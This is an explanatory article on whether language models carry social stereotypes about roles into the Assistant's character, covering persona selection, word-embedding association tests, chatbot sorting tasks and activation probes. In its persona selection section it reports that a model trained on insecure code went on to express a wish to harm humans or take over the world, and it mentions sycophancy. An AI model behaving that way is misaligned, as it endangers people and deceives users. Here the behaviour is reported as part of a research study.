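# Do a language model's internal representations of roles carry social stereotypes into its character?

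## How a stereotype about a role could become part of a model's character

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from an enormous amount of human text. That text describes secretaries, engineers, nurses and judges, and it includes people's beliefs about who does these jobs and what those workers are like. A model can therefore learn stereotypes, which are generalised beliefs about social groups, along with facts. Developers also train chatbots to act as assistants, a role people held long before chatbots existed. If a model has learned stereotypes about human assistants, some of them could become part of the character that users talk to.

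### From predicting text to playing a part

Developers make a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings to make the true continuation more probable. Good prediction takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he is quietly pursuing himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda does not know. A character that a model enacts this way is a persona. A role is a more general social position, such as nurse, judge or assistant, that a model can describe or play.

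A pretrained model already works as a crude chatbot because, given a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", it writes the Assistant's next line much as it would write any other character's. Post-training then adjusts the model on such dialogues to make helpful, accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. After this, the Assistant is the persona users meet by default. Some developers add character training, which aims to give the Assistant particular traits and values.

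Inside the model, all of this happens in numbers. The model processes text in successive layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. These lists are its activations. Each one is a point in a space with a great many dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which one property varies. The simplest recipe for a gender direction is to average the activations over many sentences about women, do the same for matching sentences about men, and subtract:

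$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{women}} - \bar{a}_{\text{men}}$$

For any new activation $a$, the dot product $a \cdot d$ measures how far $a$ lies toward the women's end. A researcher can also add a multiple of $d$ to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, and check whether the output changes.

Directions matter to this question because models reuse them. Templeton and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues cite, found internal features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that respond to human characters in ordinary text. When the researchers injected those features into the model's activations, the Assistant showed the same traits. Other researchers have found that the model's representation of the Assistant is close to its representations of helpful, professional human types. If a model represents people and the Assistant with the same features, a stereotype about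 people could also affect the Assistant's character.

### Why one trait might bring others with it

The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), an essay on why two copies of Claude, left to talk to each other, drift into ecstatic talk about consciousness and Buddhism. He argues that a model has no traits of its own and simulates characters. When asked for one trait, it simulates the sort of person who has it, and "all of that character's other traits will come along for the ride". A model trained to be helpful should therefore lean female, because the stereotype of a submissive, secretary-like helper is a woman. Alexander argues that it should also lean Christian, because the model stereotypes Christians as more helpful than other people.

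The evidence in the essay is slight. When pressed about its gender, Claude replies that it feels more female than male, even though Anthropic gave it a male name. Alexander says the effect is not very strong and that ChatGPT seems to be an exception.

The prediction goes back to an earlier essay, *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* (2023). Anthropic and its collaborators had asked models with and without training on human ratings of helpfulness many questions about politics, religion and ethics. The training produced a net shift toward liberal opinions and toward Eastern rather than Abrahamic religions. Alexander doubted that the raters had meant to reward Buddhism. He proposed that they had rewarded niceness, and that the model had learned to answer every question as a nice person would. If women are generally nicer than men, a model trained this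 way would also be more likely to say it was a woman, provided it could be made to answer. Alexander offered this as "just a theory".

Other explanations fit those results about as well. The same training raised agreement with nearly every opinion on the list, Christian and atheist alike, and an expert whom Alexander consulted suspected sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever seems to be asking. The theory can also explain different results too easily. In the 2023 essay the nice character leans more Buddhist than Christian, while in the 2025 essay the helpful character leans Christian, and one can explain either by assuming that the model holds whichever stereotype fits. Making a prediction from the theory requires measuring which groups a model associates with helpfulness before looking at the Assistant.

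### The persona selection model

Experiments on other traits provide better evidence for the general mechanism. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century and said there were 38 American states. Marks and colleagues explain both results by arguing that a person who shows the trained behavior is also more likely to show the other behavior.

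The most telling case is a variation on the code experiment in which the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The model learned from the same code examples but did not become broadly malicious. The request changed only what writing the code implied about the writer. This result is hard to explain if training merely copies surface behaviour.

Marks and colleagues generalise from such cases to what they call the persona selection model, crediting the underlying idea to several earlier writers. Pretraining, as *The persona selection model* states it formally, teaches a distribution over personas. Each training example, an input $x$ with a desired answer $y$, then serves as evidence about which persona the Assistant is. Characters who would have given that answer gain weight, and the rest lose it, roughly as in Bayes's rule:

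$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{persona})\,P(\text{persona})$$

An example with invented figures shows how training for helpfulness could bring a gender stereotype into a model's character. Suppose a pretrained model's possible assistants are weighted 30% helpful women, 20% unhelpful women, 20% helpful men and 30% unhelpful men, so that women have half the weight. Training only on helpful answers removes the unhelpful characters. The remaining women outweigh the men by 30 to 20, which gives women 60% of the weight although no training example mentioned gender. Further training on helpfulness leaves the figure at 60%, as long as helpful men and helpful women would give the same answers. A modest stereotype in the text should therefore produce a modest lean in the Assistant, which would at least fit Alexander's remark about the size of the effect.

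Real post-training is more complicated than this. Developers train the Assistant to say that it is an AI and has no gender, and the characters a model can draw on include machines as well as people. Marks and colleagues report that features related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are commonly active in conversations with the Assistant. Alexa and Siri are both conventionally female. An Assistant that leans female could therefore have acquired that tendency from Alexa alone, rather than from human secretaries, and asking it about its gender will not reveal which was the source.

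Marks and colleagues do not present the persona selection model as a full account of how chatbots behave. They leave open whether post-training also creates goals that belong to no persona, and they think the model could become less useful as developers scale up post-training. They also warn that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to read than others, which would make the theory look better supported than it is. *Story Imprinting* (2026), in which the Assistant absorbs traits from human characters who resemble it, may also conflict with the model. The persona selection model offers a mechanism by which stereotypes about gender or class could enter the Assistant's character, but its best evidence concerns malice and historical period.

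### Encoding, use and inheritance

Suppose that a model links secretaries with women. Three claims about that link tend to run together, and each needs evidence of its own.

Encoding means that the model represents the link between a role and a social group. For example, in a sentence without names or pronouns, the activations for "secretary" lie toward the women's end of the gender direction. This need not affect what the model writes. When asked for a reference letter for a secretary, it may use "they" throughout, because post-training favoured neutral wording or because no later layer uses the information.

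Use is the claim that the link changes what the model writes. For example, the letter might call the secretary "she", or praise the secretary's kindness where a letter for an engineer would praise skill. Even then, the Assistant can be free of the stereotype. A model can fill its stories with female secretaries while the Assistant shows no tendency toward femininity or deference in ordinary conversation, just as a novelist can write a deferential secretary without being deferential.

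Inheritance means that the Assistant itself takes on a stereotype about a role similar to its own. For example, because its role resembles a secretary's, it might describe itself as a woman, or defer to users as secretaries supposedly do, even in conversations that don't mention secretaries. A prompt or a steering intervention can produce such a trait in the persona of a single conversation. The default Assistant, which hasn't been told to play anyone, can have the trait only if it acquired it in training.

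### Gender, culture and status

The secretary example mixes stereotypes about gender, culture and status, which a test should separate. Cultural stereotypes attach traits to a nationality, an ethnic group or a religion, as in Alexander's guess about helpful Christians. Status stereotypes attach traits to rank, so any chief executive seems capable because of the position.

Social psychologists compare all of these stereotypes on two dimensions, warmth and competence. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues argue that people want to know whether a stranger or group has good intentions (warmth) and whether it can carry them out (competence). Many groups rate high on one and low on the other. In American stereotypes, housewives and elderly people are warm but not competent, while career women and Asians are competent but cold. Ratings from nine samples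 supported this pattern. Raters saw high-status groups as competent, and groups that competed with others for resources as cold. A flattering stereotype can therefore be part of a demeaning view of a group, which a test that counts only hostile remarks could miss.

Since women hold most secretarial jobs, observation alone cannot show whether people are judging the woman or the job. *The Effects of Occupational Status and Sex-Typed Jobs* (García-Ael, Cuadrado and Molero, 2018) separated the two in an experiment. About 1,090 Spanish adults with work experience each rated one male or female worker, who was either a chief executive or an administrative secretary at a high-tech or health company. On a five-point scale, chief executives averaged 3.65 for competence and secretaries 3.30, while their warmth ratings barely differed (2.98 and 3.09). Gender affected warmth more than the job did, with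 women averaging 3.19 and men 2.87. Participants rated male chief executives as less warm than male secretaries, but did not rate female chief executives as less warm than female secretaries. So the job and the gender each carried a stereotype, and the job's effect on warmth depended on the worker's gender. Researchers could use the same design to test language models, varying role and gender independently and scoring warmth and competence separately.

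The Assistant fits awkwardly into this scheme because it belongs in two groups. It is a subordinate who competes with nobody, like those stereotyped as warm but less competent, as women traditionally have been, but it also gives expert answers, like a high-status professional. If the argument from bundled traits is right, which group's stereotype the Assistant takes on should depend on which side of the job its training stressed, and the two influences could partly cancel.

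### Why workforce statistics do not settle the matter

Auditors often compare a model's output with official employment figures. A gap between the two is not necessarily a stereotype, and a match does not rule one out. A stereotype can be right about the direction of a difference and still mislead. People correctly guess which sex scores higher on a given trait about 85% of the time, according to a review of research by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall summarised in *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025).

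Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Stereotypes* that stereotypes arise when people give too much weight to the types that are more common in a group than in a comparison group. If 6% of men and 1% of women in some country worked in construction, "builder" would be a highly representative job for men, even though 94% of men did something else. The stereotype would exaggerate a real difference between the groups, which Bordalo and colleagues call its "kernel of truth".

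Models often exaggerate in a similar way. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared the fictional workers that several language models generated for 41 occupations with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The models generated too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones. In the median occupation, where women hold about 36% of the jobs, the models' share of women was 6.1 percentage points too low. Image generators can exaggerate much more. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), women made up between 1% and 18% of the generated scientists, compared with 48% in the labour data.

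Even so, a gap in the output does not show that the model has encoded an exaggerated belief. A system that always picks the likelier option will turn a 51% chance into a 100% result, which Alexander raises as a possible explanation for the early image generators that drew only white people. The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. *Newer Is Not Fairer* takes cleaners to be 46% female, a figure that averages janitors (about 29%) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%). The image models drew 8% to 20% women, below the share in either group, but a model that drew 46% would have matched the average without matching either occupation.

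A match with workforce figures proves just as little. A model that makes the right share of its nurses female may only have learned a true frequency. It may also describe those women as caring and the male nurses as ambitious, which counting them would not reveal. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) addresses this by prompting models for stories about fictional workers in 15 occupations. Some prompts leave out the gender, to see which one the model assigns. Others state it, to see whether the story changes when only the gender does. Only the first test has a workforce figure to compare against. The Assistant has no such figure because it belongs to no workforce, so no base rate could make a female or male lean accurate.

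### What would count against each claim

A researcher could test whether a model encodes a gender stereotype about jobs by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, on sentences about known men and women, and then applying it to sentences about secretaries and engineers that give no hint of gender. If the probe's readings for the two jobs differed no more than those of a probe trained on shuffled labels, and this held across layers and types of probe, the claim that the model encodes the stereotype would look weak. A single failed probe would be much weaker evidence against the claim, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a simple classifier misses.

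An output audit would be evidence that the model does not use the stereotype if it changed only the role and found no difference in pronouns, praise or the decisions the model recommends. The audit would have to include tasks where a trained habit of neutral wording cannot hide the effect. If erasing the gender direction leaves the output unchanged, that is evidence only that the model does not rely on that direction. If the letters still use "she", the model is using the stereotype in some other form.

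The cleanest test of inheritance would start with two copies of one pretrained model. Researchers would train one copy further on text that presents secretaries and assistants as women and the other on text that presents them as men, then give both the same post-training for helpfulness. If the two resulting Assistants described themselves and treated users in the same way, any lean they shared would need another explanation. Without such a test, there is still evidence against inheritance whenever an Assistant lacks the traits that its own pretrained model associates with the role. ChatGPT may already be an example, if Alexander is right that it does not lean female and if its pretrained model does associate assistants with women. A stock reply that it has no gender would not be enough to show that it doesn't lean female, because developers train that reply in directly.

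## Measuring stereotypes in word associations

The simplest way to look for a stereotype in a language model is to check which words it represents as similar. If "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than to "man", and "engineer" lies closer to "man", the model has encoded a link between jobs and gender. Researchers developed this test in the mid-2010s for word embeddings, which are simpler precursors of today's models, and later turned it into a sorting task for chatbots. The embedding test gives evidence that a model encodes a stereotype, while the chatbot test looks only at what the model writes and so measures whether it uses the stereotype, though in a very artificial setting.

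### Words as vectors

A word embedding gives every word in a vocabulary one vector, typically a list of about 300 numbers. A program sets these numbers by going through a large body of text and recording which words occur near which others. "Nurse" and "doctor" get similar vectors because writers use them in similar surroundings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

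$$\cos(\vec{u},\vec{v})=\frac{\vec{u}\cdot\vec{v}}{\lVert\vec{u}\rVert\,\lVert\vec{v}\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Counting how often two words occur together would be easier than comparing their embeddings, but it can give the wrong answer. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers leave out what they expect readers to assume. Counting would therefore associate nurses with men. A word's embedding draws on all the contexts in which the word appears, and the embedding of "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

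Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and ranked occupations along the resulting direction. In an embedding trained on Google News articles, homemaker, nurse and receptionist lay furthest toward "she", while maestro, skipper and protégé lay furthest toward "he". They also asked American crowd workers which occupations people stereotypically associate with each gender. The embedding's ranking correlated with the workers' answers at 0.51, so the two broadly matched but differed on many individual jobs.

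### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists measure associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, in which a person sorts words into categories by pressing one of two keys. Most people sort faster when female names share a key with family words than when they share one with career words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) adapted this test to word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replacing reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is now the standard association test for embeddings.

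The test takes four lists of words. Two contain the targets, for example $X$ = engineer, surgeon and $Y$ = nurse, secretary. The other two contain the attributes, for example $A$ = man, he, brother and $B$ = woman, she, sister. Each target word $w$ gets a score, which is its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a})-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

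A positive score means that the word lies closer to the male words. Suppose the scores are 0.12 for engineer, 0.08 for surgeon, −0.10 for nurse and −0.14 for secretary (the figures are invented). The first pair averages 0.10 and the second −0.12. To get the effect size, one divides the gap between these averages by the standard deviation of all four scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}=\frac{0.10-(-0.12)}{0.129}\approx 1.7$$

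A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal lists in every possible way, and counts how many divisions give a gap at least as large as the real one. Four words can be divided in only six ways. The real division gives the largest gap, so $p=1/6$, or about 0.17. Lists this short could not reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, however stereotyped the embedding. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 divisions, and $p$ can fall below 0.0001.

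The effect size $d$ shows how cleanly the two lists separate, and even a very faint association can separate them perfectly. Dividing all four scores by 100 would leave $d$ at 1.7, because the gap and the spread would shrink together. The effect size also cannot exceed 2, because the gap between the lists adds to the spread. With four words and the sample standard deviation, the maximum is 1.73, which the example almost reaches. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large, but that rule of thumb comes from studies of people and does not apply here.

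The $p$-value concerns words that a researcher picked, not a random sample. Some of the very small published values also depend on the assumption that the test results follow a normal distribution. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 random divisions, fitted a normal curve to the results and calculated $p$ from its tail. Counting 100,000 divisions is not enough to establish a value such as $10^{-7}$ without that assumption.

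Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human result they tried, starting with the harmless finding that people consider flowers more pleasant than insects ($d$ = 1.50). Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words ($d$ = 1.81). Female terms were closer to the arts than to mathematics ($d$ = 1.06) or science ($d$ = 1.24). The embedding was trained on about 840 billion words of web text, and nobody had designed it to learn anything about gender.

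WEAT compares groups with each other, which can hide where each group stands on its own. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) scored names separately and found that both European-American and African-American names were closer to positive emotions than to negative ones, with European-American names further toward the positive side. WEAT may also exaggerate bias. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that it does so systematically.

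### Stereotypes or employment figures?

An embedding that puts "nurse" near "woman" might mostly reflect who works as a nurse. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender scores of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in each job in the United States and found a correlation of 0.90. Sutton and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.57 for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in a preprint of *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared the two explanations. For a set of occupations, they had employment figures and the crowd's ratings, collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues, of how stereotypically male or female each one was. Taken separately, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embedding's gender bias, and women's share of employment (on a logarithmic scale) explained 41%. When Garg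 and colleagues put both into one regression, only the ratings still predicted the bias.

They also found that when the embedding placed a job further toward women than the gender makeup of its workforce would predict, the crowd tended to rate that job as more feminine than its workforce would predict too (a correlation of 0.65). This is fairly good evidence that the embedding had learned people's beliefs about jobs as well as the facts. It is not conclusive, because the employment figures were for 2015 while the news articles covered a longer period, and that mismatch weakens employment as a predictor. The high correlations with employment are consistent with this reading, because if stereotypes exaggerate real differences, as Bordalo and colleagues argue, anything that tracks the stereotype will also track the statistics.

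The same method shows ethnic stereotypes and how stereotypes change over time. In the Google News embedding, the occupations closest to Asian surnames included professor, physicist and scientist, and those closest to Hispanic surnames included housekeeper and janitor. Garg and colleagues also used separate embeddings trained on text from each decade of the twentieth century. On average, occupations became less associated with men from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of those occupations grew. The adjectives most associated with women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" by 1990.

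### Removing the gender direction

If one direction encodes a word's gender, subtracting that direction should remove the stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed doing this for words that are gender-neutral by definition, such as "receptionist", but not for words such as "queen". Sutton and colleagues applied a simple version, removing the difference between "himself" and "herself" from every vector. The correlation between the occupations' gender scores and British employment fell from 0.57 to 0.18 and was no longer statistically significant.

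Removing the gender direction left other associations in place. Male names had been closer to words about work, and female names closer to words about family. The removal closed only 37.5% of the distance between the two groups of names that Caliskan and colleagues had used.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined embeddings after debiasing and found that words previously associated with women still clustered together, as did words previously associated with men. A simple classifier could still predict the original gender association of a supposedly neutral word. For example, "receptionist" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it would still be close to other stereotypically female words.

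Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about such indirect links. In their embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of that association to gender. They designed their full method to reduce indirect bias too, but Gonen and Goldberg dispute how far it succeeded. A WEAT score near zero after debiasing is weak evidence that an embedding has lost a stereotype, because the debiasing removes exactly what the test measures and the association may persist among words that the test leaves out.

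### How much depends on the word lists

Even without debiasing, the choice of words can change the result. The career test of Caliskan and colleagues used eight male names (John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff and Bill) and eight female ones. When Sutton and colleagues replaced these with a much longer list of baby names, the difference in how strongly male and female names were associated with work and family almost disappeared. Perhaps the original names belong to a generation with more traditional careers, or perhaps the long list contains many rare names with unreliable vectors. Either way, sixteen names are too few to conclude that the embedding associates men in general with work.

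Word lists are even harder to adapt to another culture. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) had to alter the English lists because some words have no meaningful Dutch translation. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) extends the test to other European languages. A translated list also tests only the stereotypes that its original authors thought worth testing. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) notes that an expert in the United States may not think to test for caste, and so could miss prejudice attached to certain Indian surnames. The paper instead generates tests automatically from the embedding.

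Words with more than one meaning cause another difficulty. In the embedding that Sutton and colleagues used, "secretary" was among the occupations most associated with men, alongside manager and engineer. They do not say why, but the embedding was trained on Wikipedia and newswire text, which often mention secretaries of state and defence. An embedding has only one vector per word, so the same vector represents cabinet ministers and typists. A researcher who relied on the score alone would conclude that the model does not stereotype secretaries as female, or that it stereotypes them as male.

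### When a word's vector depends on its sentence

Later language models largely avoid this problem because they compute a word's vector from the sentence around it. The activations for "secretary" in "The secretary of state flew to Geneva" differ from those in "The secretary typed the letter", so the word no longer has a single vector for WEAT to compare.

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* adapts the test to compare sentences instead of words. A researcher puts each target and attribute word into a sentence, obtains a vector for the sentence, and applies the WEAT formulas unchanged. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes the method of Kurita and colleagues, who also generated their test sentences from templates. Guo and Caliskan (2021) instead measured the associations across many contexts, which gives a distribution of effect sizes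 and shows how much the result varies between sentences.

These adaptations require the researcher to choose a template and a layer. A template can add associations, and a model with 32 layers has 32 sets of vectors, which may give different results. WEAT also measures only distances between words, so it can miss information that the activations hold in another form. This is one reason researchers now train probes.

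### A word association test for chatbots

Companies often do not let outsiders see the activations of their best models. They also train those models not to express prejudice, so direct questions reveal little. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 an existing set of ambiguous questions designed to elicit stereotypes, and 98% of the time it correctly answered that there was not enough information. They therefore designed a test that needs only a prompt and never mentions bias.

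The prompt lists words in random order, such as "wedding", "office", "relatives" and "salary". It tells the model to write one of two names, Julia or Ben, after each word. If $N(a,X_a)$ is the number of stereotypically female words that the model assigns to Julia, $N(b,X_b)$ the number of stereotypically male words it assigns to Ben, and the other two counts are the assignments that go against the stereotype, then

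$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)}+\frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)}-1$$

The score runs from −1 (every word goes against the stereotype) to 1 (every word fits it). In one version, GPT-4 chose "girl" or "boy" for each of fourteen school subjects. It gave "girl" five arts or humanities subjects, plus biology and chemistry, and gave "boy" five sciences, plus philosophy and history. Five of the seven subjects in each group fit the stereotype, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

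Anyone repeating the test should check which denominators they are using, because Bai and colleagues' formula and worked example differ. The formula divides by the number of words each name received, while the example divides by the length of each word list. In the example, Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, for a score of 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Under the formula, three of Julia's four words are wedding words and six of Ben's ten are office words, so the score is 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the score by word list. That version is safer because a model that gave every word to Julia would score 0, whereas the printed formula would divide by zero.

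Bai and colleagues tested eight chat models on 21 stereotypes. The supplement by Bai and colleagues gives these average scores for the three tests that link men and women to work, study and power:

| Model | Home or career | Humanities or science | Powerless or powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
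| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The more capable models of the time mostly scored higher. Claude 3 Opus almost always assigned home words to women and career words to men. The small models scored close to zero. For the three smallest, the confidence intervals on the science test include zero, although the paper describes the link between boys and science as present in all eight models. A low score may mean only that a model sorted the words haphazardly.

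The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. On the career test, Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 0.04 with the original prompts, which is effectively no stereotype, but 0.38 with one variation and 0.65 with another.

Race gives an even clearer example. GPT-4 scored 0.998 when choosing between the words "black" and "white", assigning unpleasant words to "black" almost every time. It scored −0.003 when choosing between typically Black and typically White family names. The colour words have old associations with darkness and mourning that have nothing to do with people, which may inflate the first score. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Aligned but Blind*. They argue that training a model to avoid prejudice can make it less likely to represent race at all, and that this increases its bias on indirect tests. On that account, GPT-4 scored high because it did not represent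 the question as being about race.

### What the sorting task measures

A model that pairs "wedding" with Julia may hold a stereotype, or it may have inferred which answer the exercise seems to call for. The prompt doesn't allow "either" as an answer and gives no other basis for choosing, so the conventional pairing is the obvious choice. A person who rejects the stereotype could complete the list in the same way. Bai and colleagues partly accept this, and they do not necessarily want a model to score zero, because a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

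The forced choice also exaggerates small preferences. A model that gives "Ben" a slightly higher probability than the other name for "office" may write "Ben" nearly every time. A score of 0.95 therefore means the model's choices are consistent, but the association behind them could be strong or weak. Where a developer provides the probabilities of the two names, comparing them would be more informative than counting answers.

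None of the three gender tests covers particular roles, though a researcher could easily replace the career words with "nurse", "judge" or "assistant". A result for "assistant" would show only which name the model puts next to the word, not that a chatbot's own character is feminine.

### Newer models and other languages

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) later found similar patterns with the same test in seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. The models had to assign positive and negative words to "transgender" or "cisgender" in English and Spanish. In most categories and in both languages, they tended to give the negative words to "transgender", although they showed no bias when asked directly. The agreement between the languages makes a quirk of the English words an unlikely explanation, but English and Spanish share much of their culture,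 and large models learn from both at once.

All seven models predate the current generation, which usually reasons at length before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* repeated the tests of Bai and colleagues with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning lowers the scores for some kinds of bias but not others. GPT-4's average score also fell, from 0.40 to 0.24, when Bai and colleagues told it to treat all groups equally. Because scores depend on these conditions, a report of one should state the prompt and whether the model could reason first. A researcher can also give the test to a model that is playing an assigned persona, to see whether the associations change.

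### Do association scores predict behaviour?

Measuring associations is most useful if they predict what a model will do. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) compared WEAT scores with the bias of systems that used the same embeddings to work out whom a pronoun referred to or to detect hate speech. They found no reliable correlation across tasks and languages. Cao and colleagues (2022) also found little correlation between internal and external measures of bias in models whose vectors depend on context.

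Bai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparisons were badly matched, since the association test and the task often concerned different things. They wrote decision tasks to match each of their word lists. After the wedding and office words, for example, GPT-4 had to write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across all the stereotypes, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 made such decisions half the time, one with a score of 1 would make them about 73% of the time.

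Bai and colleagues then compared the sorting task with embeddings. OpenAI does not release GPT-4's internal vectors, so they used vectors from two separate embedding models that the company sells. WEAT scores from these also predicted GPT-4's decisions, but less well than the sorting task did. They made a fairer comparison with Llama 3 8B, whose activations anyone can inspect. Across the 21 stereotypes, WEAT scores from the middle of the network matched the model's sorting quite closely (a correlation of 0.73 at layer 13). At the final layer the correlation was 0.30 and not statistically significant. A researcher who had tested only that layer, which seems the natural choice because it is closest to the output, would have missed most of the agreement. For individual prompts, the correlation was mostly not significant at any layer.

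The link to decisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt. By the time it assigned the workshops, it had already written "Julia" next to "wedding" and "Ben" next to "management". Language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so the list may have influenced the decision. Bai and colleagues chose this design to pair each association score with a decision, as a psychologist would pair two answers from one person. They concede that the tasks closely resemble each other and that the correlation serves "primarily as a sanity check". Giving the two tasks in separate conversations, and comparing results across many models or many stereotypes, would remove the list's influence.

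The two kinds of measure also disagree in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (Sabir and Sharma, 2025), which examined sentences that mention a job and an action, such as a developer slapping someone. The job words had higher WEAT scores than the verbs, but the verbs shifted the estimated probabilities further toward male pronouns. Those estimates were GPT-2 probabilities adjusted using word similarity, so they differ somewhat from GPT-2's own.

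A model can show no overall bias on the association test and still discriminate. Bai and colleagues found no overall bias against Asian or Hispanic names in the sorting task. But when GPT-4 had to match two candidates with two jobs, it tended to recommend people with those names for the lower-status job and people with White names for the higher-status one. This may be because the name tests used words of approval and dislike, such as "love" and "awful", which are closer to warmth than to competence. To predict these recommendations, the tests would need words about status.

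## Probing a model's activations for the gender, race and class attached to a job

An association test can find only the stereotypes that its word lists cover. A probe learns from labelled examples how a model's activations differ when, for instance, a user is a woman rather than a man. A researcher can then apply the probe to text that names a job but no gender. Its readings can be evidence that the model encodes a link between the job and a gender, but not that the model uses that link. To test whether it does, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

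### How to train a probe

The researcher first writes several hundred messages in which users state their gender, such as "Hi, I'm a woman. Can you help me plan a trip?" The model processes each message while the researcher records its activations at every layer, usually at the last word fragment, since by then the model has processed the whole message. For each layer, a standard algorithm then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best predict the label from the activations $a$:

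$$P(\text{woman}\mid a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

The weights $w$ form a direction, as the difference between two averages does, but they are fitted to separate the two groups as well as possible. The researcher keeps the layer whose probe does best on messages held back from training, gives the model a message such as "I work as a nurse", and reads the probe's probability.

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen woman's message higher than a randomly chosen man's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

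A high AUC does not guarantee that the probe has learned to detect the intended attribute. With thousands of numbers per message and only a few hundred messages, a probe can fit even meaningless labels, which is the reason for the comparison with a probe trained on shuffled labels. A probe can also learn a pattern peculiar to its dataset. In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a probe trained on indirect clues to patients' race linked White patients with Russia because Russian was the language most often recorded for them.

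Stereotypes in the probe's training text are a more serious problem. If the women in the training messages mostly discuss clothing design, the probe will classify anyone who discusses clothing design as a woman, whatever the model assumes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided this by training only on plain introductions. They also added a "no information" category for users who had not described themselves, because a probe with two options has to label every user a man or a woman, even when the model has assumed neither.

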